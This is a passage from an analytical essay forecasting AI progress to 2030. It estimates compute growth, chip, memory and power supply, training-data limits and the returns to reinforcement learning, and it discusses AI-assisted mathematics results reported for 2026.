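
### Counting orders of magnitude

Shulman uses computation instead of years. AI researchers could hardly have expected to succeed in the 1950s, when they had less computing power than an insect's brain. At the other extreme, a developer with enough compute to repeat evolution, with some obvious shortcuts, would very probably succeed. Human-level AI should require an amount of compute between these two. Someone with no better information could spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in that range, giving 10^25 operations about the same weight as 10^30 or 10^35.

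The years in which compute grows fastest then have the highest chance of success. Shulman says the compute used on AI systems has grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little over half of that growth came before 2010, so the pace since then has been about four times as fast. Shulman expected the current expansion to cover about half the remaining distance within ten years or so, and so put about half the probability of success in that period.

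Benjamin Todd expects growth in both compute and the research workforce to slow between about 2028 and 2032. If AI cannot contribute substantially to AI research by then, Todd thinks the chance of it gaining that ability in any given year will fall sharply.

Suppose that the total effort needed is equally likely to lie in any of the six orders of magnitude above the effort so far. If effort crosses $n$ of them, the chance of success is

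$$P = \frac{n}{6}$$

If effort rises a hundredfold over six years, it covers two of the six orders of magnitude, and the chance of success by then is one in three. If growth then slows to 8% a year, the next order of magnitude takes thirty years and adds only one in six to that chance. The probability of success rises by about 5.6 percentage points a year for the first six years and about 0.6 a year for the next thirty. If the first six years pass without success, four orders of magnitude remain, and a forecaster would give the next thirty years a one in four chance.

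On this model, a compute shortage directly discounts the chance of success. If scarce chips limited growth in effort to one order of magnitude in the first six years, that chance would fall from one in three to one in six.

Every assumption behind the calculation is open to question, starting with the range of six orders of magnitude. If three orders remain, the same hundredfold increase gives a two in three chance of closing the gap. If twelve remain, the chance is one in six. Biological Anchors estimated the gap at about twelve orders as of 2020, but growth in effective compute has since closed about half of it.

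One way to check the range is to look at what earlier growth in compute achieved. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Besiroglu counts nine or ten orders of magnitude of compute growth over the past ten years of AI progress. Erdil's colleague Matthew Barnett listed games, language and mathematical reasoning as the areas AI had mastered, and thought only one or two major hurdles remained. That is about three orders of magnitude per area. At that rate, one or two hurdles would take three to six more, and five hurdles would take fifteen. But three areas are too few to establish a rate, and someone else might divide the same progress into ten. Erdil also doubts that compute can keep growing by nine orders of magnitude a decade.

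Spreading the probability evenly also assumes that more effort eventually works. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that closing the gap requires an idea that extra effort won't bring any closer, the calculation applies only to the other 70%, and the estimate falls from one in three to 23%. If Byrnes is right that the missing algorithm needs little compute, crossing orders of magnitude matters mostly because cheaper compute lets more people experiment.

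### What the 2026 mathematics results add

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI solved several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In May OpenAI announced that AI had settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down, and in October it published hundreds of further results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

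Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. In August, Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, although Anthropic reported that the attempt produced an advance on a related question. About three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

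In 2025 Byrnes argued against the search argument using the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which he said even billions of dollars might not be enough to solve. Companies were spending billions on AI that could do mathematics, among many other things, and a year and a half later that was enough to solve it. The Lindy rule would also have misled forecasters. In January 2026 the hypothesis had been open for 166 years, so the rule gave it a 0.6% chance of being solved within the year. The rule failed because it could not account for a new and much more powerful way of searching.

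These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence that investment will lead to missing AI methods, partly because an expert guided the most famous search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that this work took months, whereas OpenAI got most of its October results from a single prompt each.

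It is also unclear how new the ideas in the proof are. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prized the problem partly because a solution would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Alpöge published it only as computer code because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians will need a long time to extract the main ideas. If they find a deep new one, Benson-Tilson's argument about creativity will look much weaker. If the proof is an enormous combination of existing techniques, the argument could survive, but combining existing techniques would then have achieved far more than most critics had assumed it could.

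### Work that nobody can check exactly

Alpöge and Claude were searching for something that a computer can check. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the day after its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent program accepted the full proof, 17 million lines of code, in less than 28 minutes.

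Suppose that one in 10,000 candidate ideas works, and that a test always passes the good idea but also passes 1% of the bad ones. About 101 candidates then pass, and only one of them works. A second test with independent errors would leave about two, and a third would almost certainly leave only the good one. Researchers can therefore search with an unreliable test if they can repeat it and its errors are independent. But if the test measures the wrong thing, such as how convincing an answer sounds, the same bad ideas pass every time and repetition doesn't help.

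Even in mathematics, checking has gaps. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models found several bugs in proof-checking programs in 2026, which led programmers to build more and better checkers. Torres also reports that, according to Bastounis and colleagues, the Lean proof that came with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof, so the computer had checked a valid argument that was different from the one in the paper.

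AI research falls between mathematics and work that depends entirely on judgement. Experiments produce measurable results, such as the error on a test, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. When Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that checking this could take $10 million training runs, Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would be expensive. Shulman hoped that AI could learn research skills from cheaper problems in mathematics and programming, and from experiments on small networks. The mathematics results don't settle whether skills carry over in this way. Williams thinks AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

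There is evidence that gains in fields such as mathematics and programming partly carry over to other work. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, did better than its predecessor on law questions as well as in mathematics and programming, but human raters did not prefer its personal writing. AI can also find mistakes in arguments that no computer has formally checked. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in it. But finding an error in a proof is easier than judging which research question is worth asking, and models designed no useful evaluations in METR's November tests.

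A forecaster can apply this distinction to parts of a capability. In a month-long programming project, automated tests can show whether the code runs, gives the right outputs and is fast enough. If AI lacks a method for that part of the work, developers who invest heavily have a good chance of finding one within a few years. The tests can't show whether the customer asked for the right program, or whether other engineers will be able to maintain it in five years. Human ratings of these are slow to collect, and some mistakes take years to show up. The discount for missing methods should therefore be smaller for projects with complete specifications and good tests than for projects where the AI has to decide what to build.

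## Estimating how many chips and how much power can be added

Whether developers are looking for new methods or scaling up the ones they have, they can only use chips that somebody has made and connected to electricity. To estimate how much compute the industry can add in a given year, a forecaster can work out how much each scarce input would support and take the smallest figure:

$$S = \min(L, M, K, P)$$

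Here $S$ is the computing power the industry can add, and $L$, $M$, $K$ and $P$ are the amounts that the year's new supplies of logic chips, memory, packaging and electricity could each support. Suppose there are enough logic chips for 12 million AI chips, packaging for 10 million, power for 9 million and memory for 8 million. The industry can then add 8 million AI chips. Doubling the packaging would add nothing, and 25% more memory would add only one million, because power would then run out.

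This rule is easy to apply to the wrong numbers. An input that grows slowly, like the US grid, limits the total only once AI is using all of it. But a Stanford course calculator takes the minimum of several growth rates, including 45% a year for chip production and 15% for power, so its default settings give 15% growth in supply.

### From factories to finished chips

To make an AI chip, a factory prints logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, on a silicon wafer. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic. A packaging plant then joins the logic and memory on one base. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic and does much of the packaging, using a process called CoWoS.

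Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic, memory and packaging as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, all in short supply since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* points out that these companies could get more logic by outbidding other customers, such as PC makers, but had to wait for new capacity to get more packaging or memory.

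Packaging has become less scarce. TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024, and techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection that the shortfall would shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

Memory has become a bigger constraint. It rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Prices suggest that this reflects a shortage, not just more memory per chip. Manufacturers increased output of high-bandwidth memory partly by converting factories that made ordinary memory. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here* reports that the price of one common type of PC memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson expects little relief before new factories open in 2028.

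Logic chips may be the next shortage. TSMC said in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter still, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, quotes TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, as unable to tell whether the gap would widen or narrow in the longer run, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC was expanding. TSMC plans to double output of its newest chips in 2027 and to add three factories for the previous generation. It said on its October earnings call that one of these, newly announced, should start mass production in the first half of 2028. A shortage of logic chips that forecasters can see now could therefore last one to two years even if TSMC responds at once.

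TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only 5% to 9% a year. AI compute has grown much faster because AI has taken a larger share of the wafers and each wafer yields more compute. If the total computing power of new AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the compute from each wafer grows 1.4-fold, AI will need 1.8 times as many wafers every year. Starting from 12% of advanced logic capacity in 2025, AI would use all of it by about 2029 if that capacity grew 8% a year, or by about 2030 if it grew 20%. Phone and PC makers would be paying much higher prices well before then.

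### How much compute is already installed

Because AI chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) mentions signs of a further slowdown but says these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Individual suppliers can still expand very quickly. Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped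 in a single quarter of 2026.

The total stock has grown faster than sales because it started very small. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, which means they sold about 13 million during 2025. With 2.5-fold growth, they would sell 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, bringing the total to 53 million and then 137 million.

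These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales typically span a factor of two. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply that about 44 million H100-equivalents were in use in July 2026, a third more than this growth path would give. Sold chips also take time to install. About 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

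A chip's arithmetic speed is also an imperfect guide to how much work it can do. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even so, Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

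A leading developer can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, because each developer has only a fraction of the total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of those in operation, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If the top two developers start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total each year, they will have about 80% within five years, and after that they can't keep growing faster than chip production.

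### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

In 2024 Epoch AI published the first full estimate of these limits, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It asked how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 GW) | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips (20–400 million H100-equivalents) | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
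| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and roughly what fourfold annual growth would produce. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler number formats to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

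To estimate the power supply, Epoch AI assumed that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. The estimate is somewhat cautious because it relied on the supply that utilities were already planning.

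Production of AI chips has grown faster than the middle of Epoch AI's projected range of 30% to 100% a year. If better designs account for 1.3- to 1.4-fold of the 2.5-fold growth since 2024, production has grown by roughly 80% to 90% a year. Epoch AI also estimated that the world would have to make about 100 million H100-equivalents for one developer to get the 20 million that such a run needs. At the current growth rate, yearly sales will pass 100 million in early 2028.

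The largest training runs have grown more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Our World in Data puts the largest known run at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 47 times the compute of GPT-4, released three and a half years earlier, or threefold growth a year. The true growth may be faster, because GPT-4 was unusually large for its time and about half of notable models, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level.

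At the 2024 study's ratio of one H100-equivalent per 10^22 FLOP, GPT-6 Astra would have needed only about 94,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.2% of those installed. The number would be several times higher if the run was short or used its chips inefficiently. Epoch AI's 2025 report put the share at about 2.5%, perhaps using a different counting method. Either way, a chip shortage does not seem to have limited the largest run, and developers have been using most of their compute for other things.

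### Forecasts of power for the largest run

Later forecasts broadly agree with the 2024 study about power. Epoch AI's 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, forecasts that the largest training run will need about 10 GW in 2030. Epoch AI also found that the power used by the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. If that continues, the largest will use 9 GW by 2030. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, gives a range of 4 to 16 GW. These forecasts extend much the same trends, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

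Epoch AI and EPRI calculate the growth in power as

$$g_P = \frac{g_C}{g_E \times g_D}$$

where $g_C$ is yearly growth in training compute, $g_E$ is growth in energy efficiency and $g_D$ is growth in the length of training runs. If compute grows 4.5-fold, efficiency 1.4-fold and length 1.15-fold, power grows 2.8-fold. In the past it grew 2.2-fold, partly because runs were getting longer faster. Many now last over 100 days, and developers don't want to spend a year training a model while methods improve. They will have to use more power at once or accept slower growth in compute. The forecast describes what developers would want, and Epoch AI and EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply it.

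### Generation and grid connection

The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity and produced an average of 477 GW in 2023, so a 10 GW training run would use about 2% of average output. It is harder to get that much power to one place by a certain date. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity but connects new users and power plants too slowly. Before connecting a large project, grid operators have to study how it will change power flows and whether the network needs upgrades. They generally take projects in the order they applied, so a valuable project can wait behind one that may never be built.

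The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that plants that started operating in 2025 had taken a median of five years from their request. A data centre's own wait can be shorter or longer than a power plant's. Equipment adds further delays. In 2024 Epoch AI found that a new transformer could take up to two years to arrive and a transmission line about ten years to complete. Buyers who order gas turbines now may wait until 2032.

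Developers have nevertheless built very large sites quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. These are the projects that succeeded, often with the best sites and the most money, so they show what a leading developer can do but are weak evidence about the average data centre.

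### Ways to get power sooner

A developer can avoid much of the wait by generating power on site. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the cost of a gas plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 if it captured 95% of its carbon emissions. At $900, plants for a 10 GW training run would cost $9 billion, compared with about $200 billion for the computing cluster. Even if the turbine shortage tripled that price, the plants would add less than 15% to the cost of the cluster. Paying more does less to speed up turbine deliveries, but developers with enough land can use solar panels with batteries instead.

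Flexible demand could free up a lot of existing capacity. Utilities build enough plants for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use, which is equivalent to about 22 hours at full power and a trivial loss for a training run. They did not model local transmission limits, so some of the 76 GW would be in places where data centres couldn't use it. Gillett adds that current connection rules give customers little credit for offering this flexibility.

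Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Each site works on part of the data, and the sites then exchange updates to the model. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre. In the 2024 study, spreading training over several sites raised the upper limit on power from 5 GW to 45 GW, provided the connections between sites were fast enough. Epoch AI thought the extra fibre-optic cable would be cheap compared with the chips.

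### Whether power is the limit or a modest extra cost

Power is a modest cost for a developer that can get as much as it wants at today's prices. An H100 costs about $30,000. The 2024 study estimated that building gas plants with carbon capture to power it would cost up to $4,000 and running them $2,000, adding about 20% to the cost of the chip. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 a dollar would buy eight times as much computing power, and each unit of computing power would need a quarter of the electricity. A dollar's worth of chips would then use twice as much electricity, and power would add about 40%. Developers willing to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for chips would probably pay that too.

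People who think power is the binding limit reply that extra money can't get a transmission line built in two years. Gillett quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang predicting that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

TSMC's planning suggests that chips are scarcer than power for now. The company sent a team to the US to check on power supplies and data centre construction, and says that demand for its chips exceeds supply even after allowing for limits on both. TSMC benefits from sounding confident, but it would lose money if it built factories for chips that customers couldn't install and power. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity this year, up from the maximum of $56 billion it announced in January.

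The balance is likely to change as the number of chips grows. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, down from about 2 kilowatts two years earlier. If this keeps falling at the same rate and chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's AI chips will need:

| End of | Chips sold to date (millions of H100-equivalents) | Kilowatts for each | Total power |
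|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 0.84 | 45 GW |
| 2027 | 137 | 0.62 | 85 GW |
| 2028 | 345 | 0.47 | 160 GW |
| 2029 | 870 | 0.35 | 300 GW |
| 2030 | 2,170 | 0.26 | 560 GW |

The figure for 2026 looks about right, since Gartner's forecasts for this year imply roughly 41 GW for AI. The figure for 2030 is more than the average output of all US power plants combined, and nearly twice what Gartner expects all data centres to need. The industry would have to add 75 GW in 2028 alone. The US has received about 72% of AI computing power since 2022, and the same share of 75 GW would be 54 GW. By comparison, the US added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year during the gas boom of 2000 to 2010.

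So chip sales can't keep growing at this rate until 2030 unless efficiency improves much faster or the world builds power plants at an unprecedented pace. Memory and logic seem likely to be the tightest limits in 2027, and power could well be the tightest from about 2028. If AI had 150 GW in 2030, about half of Gartner's total for data centres, it could run about 580 million H100-equivalents. Total computing power would then have grown about 1.8-fold a year from the end of 2026, instead of 2.5-fold.

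### Three compute paths to 2030

A forecast needs a definite compute path. Three are enough to cover most of the plausible range: the trend in the largest training run continues, its growth halves, or its growth falls to a quarter. Because the growth is exponential, halving it means halving its logarithm. Training compute has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010, which is 0.63 orders of magnitude. Half of that is 0.32 orders of magnitude, or 2.1-fold a year, and a quarter is 0.16, or 1.4-fold. Starting from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and using the 2024 study's ratios of compute to chips and power, the paths are:

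| Path | Growth per year | Largest run, September 2028 | Largest run, September 2030 | Chips for the 2030 run | Power for the 2030 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 4.3-fold | 1.7 × 10^28 | 3.2 × 10^29 | 32 million | 10 GW |
| Growth halves | 2.1-fold | 4.0 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^28 | 1.7 million | 0.5 GW |
| Growth quarters | 1.4-fold | 1.9 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 0.4 million | 0.1 GW |

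For the trend to continue, one developer would have to use 32 million H100-equivalents for about five months. If the world had 580 million by then and the developer had 15% of them, the training run would take over a third of the developer's chips. It would also need 10 GW of power, almost certainly spread over several sites, and enough money to pay for the chips and power. This is physically possible, but the largest training runs would have to grow faster than they have since GPT-4, and the developer would have to use a much larger share of its chips for the run than seems to have been used for GPT-6 Astra.

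If growth halved, the largest run of 2030 would need about as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A shortage of chips or power could hardly keep the run that small. It would stay that small only if developers ran short of money or decided that they gained more from experiments, reasoning training and inference than from one enormous run.

The halved rate is a much better fit for a leading developer's total compute. If AI has 150 GW of power in 2030, the world's computing power grows 1.8-fold a year, and a developer that doubles its share over the four years to then increases its compute about 2.2-fold a year. Someone who thinks that capabilities depend on total compute should therefore expect growth to fall towards the halved rate, probably from about 2028, while one who thinks they depend mainly on the largest training run has little physical reason to depart from the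 trend before 2030.

For total compute to grow at only a quarter of the trend, chip sales would have to stop growing. If manufacturers sold 33 million H100-equivalents every year from 2026 to 2030, the stock would grow about 1.4-fold a year. Because a dollar buys roughly 30% more computing power each year, sales would stay flat only if buyers cut their spending. If spending stayed constant, the stock would still grow about 1.6-fold a year. The lowest path therefore requires a collapse in investment, a war or blockade that stops production in Taiwan, or governments that refuse to let developers build.

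## Checking whether training data or communication delays set a limit

A developer could get the 32 million chips and 10 GW of power that the fastest compute path requires in 2030 and still have trouble using them. Models learn from text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Training steps also have to run one after another, so beyond some point extra chips would sit idle much of the time.

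### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when developers will run out of public text written by people. It counts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words (100 tokens make about 80 English words). The 2024 revision estimates that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of text each. At roughly four bytes a token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this comes to 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

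Much of that text is too repetitive or badly written to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues thought that 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text was good enough for training. But a model can learn more from good text by training on it several times. They cite experiments suggesting that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size, and they assumed no more than five. For example, if a fifth of the text is usable and repetition quadruples its value, the stock is worth about 400 trillion tokens, which is close to their estimate for 2028.

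To get the most capable model from a given amount of compute, a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter, meaning each adjustable number in the network. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run of $C$ FLOP needs

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

tokens. By this formula, a run would need all 400 trillion tokens once it reached 5 × 10^28 FLOP. In 2024 the largest datasets had roughly 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers would probably use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Many developers train a smaller model on more text, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out about a year earlier, at 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

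The original 2022 version projected that developers would run out of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. The date moved mostly because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated sources, and that training on repeated text still helped a lot. The web itself probably grows by less than 10% a year.

Text use so far seems roughly in line with the forecast. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. The leading American developers don't publish such figures, but the formula gives about 56 trillion tokens for GPT-6 Astra, a seventh of the stock. That share would be about a third if OpenAI used five times as many tokens per parameter, and lower if much of the compute went into something other than learning from text.

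Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that growth in pre-training stalled in about 2024. That would push the date back, but it doesn't show that text was already scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a different explanation. Making models a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, and developers also need their chips for customers and experiments.

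### Ways round a shortage of text

Repetition is the simplest remedy, but the 400 trillion tokens already include it, so a forecaster shouldn't count it again.

Images and video could add to the supply of training data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and guessed that each image or second was worth about 22 tokens. On those numbers, each medium might contribute about as much data as text. Because the compute of a training run grows with the square of its data, tripling the data would allow a run with about nine times the compute, equal to 18 months of growth on the fastest path. It is uncertain how much a model learns about reasoning or programming from video. Researchers have found some benefit from mixing media, but have done little work on how far that benefit extends.

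Using private messages and social media posts might delay the shortage by another year and a half, according to Villalobos and colleagues, but it would seriously violate people's privacy, and no single company holds all of them. Paying people to write is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

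AI can write that much cheaply. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or over 36 trillion a year. The difficulty is keeping the quality high. When researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, the text became more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human writing reduced the problem. Machine-written data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a developer can generate a thousand programs, run them all, and train only on those that pass the tests.

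Epoch AI also estimated how much compute it would take to generate training data with a model. A model that reasons step by step uses about ten times as much compute per answer, and its answers are about as good as those of a model with ten times the training compute. A developer could therefore use today's model to write the training data for one ten times larger, and writing the data would take about as much compute as the training. If that is right, a shortage of text would double the compute needed for a run and set a developer back about six months on the fastest compute path. But as of 2024, nobody had shown that this worked for the main training of a leading model, and the gains would be limited if checks on the generated data missed mistakes.

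### Whether reinforcement learning can take over

Developers trained their reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. For this method, developers need tasks with checkable answers more than they need text.

One objection is that each attempt teaches the model very little. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it passed or failed gives on average

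$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when $p$ is 50% and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%, even if the attempt was 50,000 tokens long. When a model learns from text, by contrast, it gets a correction at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), puts the information from reinforcement learning at less than a ten-thousandth as much per FLOP.

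Ord also used charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models to estimate the returns to compute. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute for thinking raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord combined this with estimates of how thinking time compares with pre-training, and concluded that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

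Early increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to total training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that developers were close to this point and that one more tenfold increase would be the last to add little to the total.

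Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for these ratios is thin. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the charts, so Ord had to read slopes off a few points. Better methods can also make the slope much steeper, and in one comparison a newer method more than doubled it. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude needed, so a ratio of 10,000 would become 100 and a ratio of a million would become 1,000. Ord's numbers are a reasonable description of OpenAI's early methods, but a weak basis for a forecast. A year after Ord wrote, METR's time horizons were growing as fast as ever, so poor returns from reinforcement learning had not yet slowed overall progress. This is consistent with Ord's argument, because he expected further gains from letting models think for longer.

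The other objection is that a model might improve only at the kind of task it practises. Within one kind of task, the gains are fairly predictable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits success rates with an S-curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model is halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used smaller runs to correctly predict the result of one that took 100,000 chip-hours. It also reports that different training recipes levelled off at different success rates, so the ceiling was not a fixed property of reinforcement learning. But the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems.

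Results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows steady improvement on tasks the model had not seen in training, but doesn't explain how much they differed from the training tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. When the researchers nearly doubled the compute of their Qwen runs, curves fitted to the earlier results predicted the mathematics scores well, but the programming and planning scores less well.

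Cheng and colleagues also gave each model 1,024 tries at every problem. In mathematics, training usually raised the share of problems solved on the first try but lowered the share solved at least once, which suggests that the model used some of its existing methods more often and lost some rare ones. But on a puzzle that Qwen could hardly do before, training raised both shares, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

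Simple games allow tests over a wider range of compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) predicted how well game-playing agents would do with up to 100 times more compute. In the game Craftax, ten times the compute added about 224 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough for the agent with more compute to outscore the other about 78% of the time. The paper argues against expecting such laws in every environment, because the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute.

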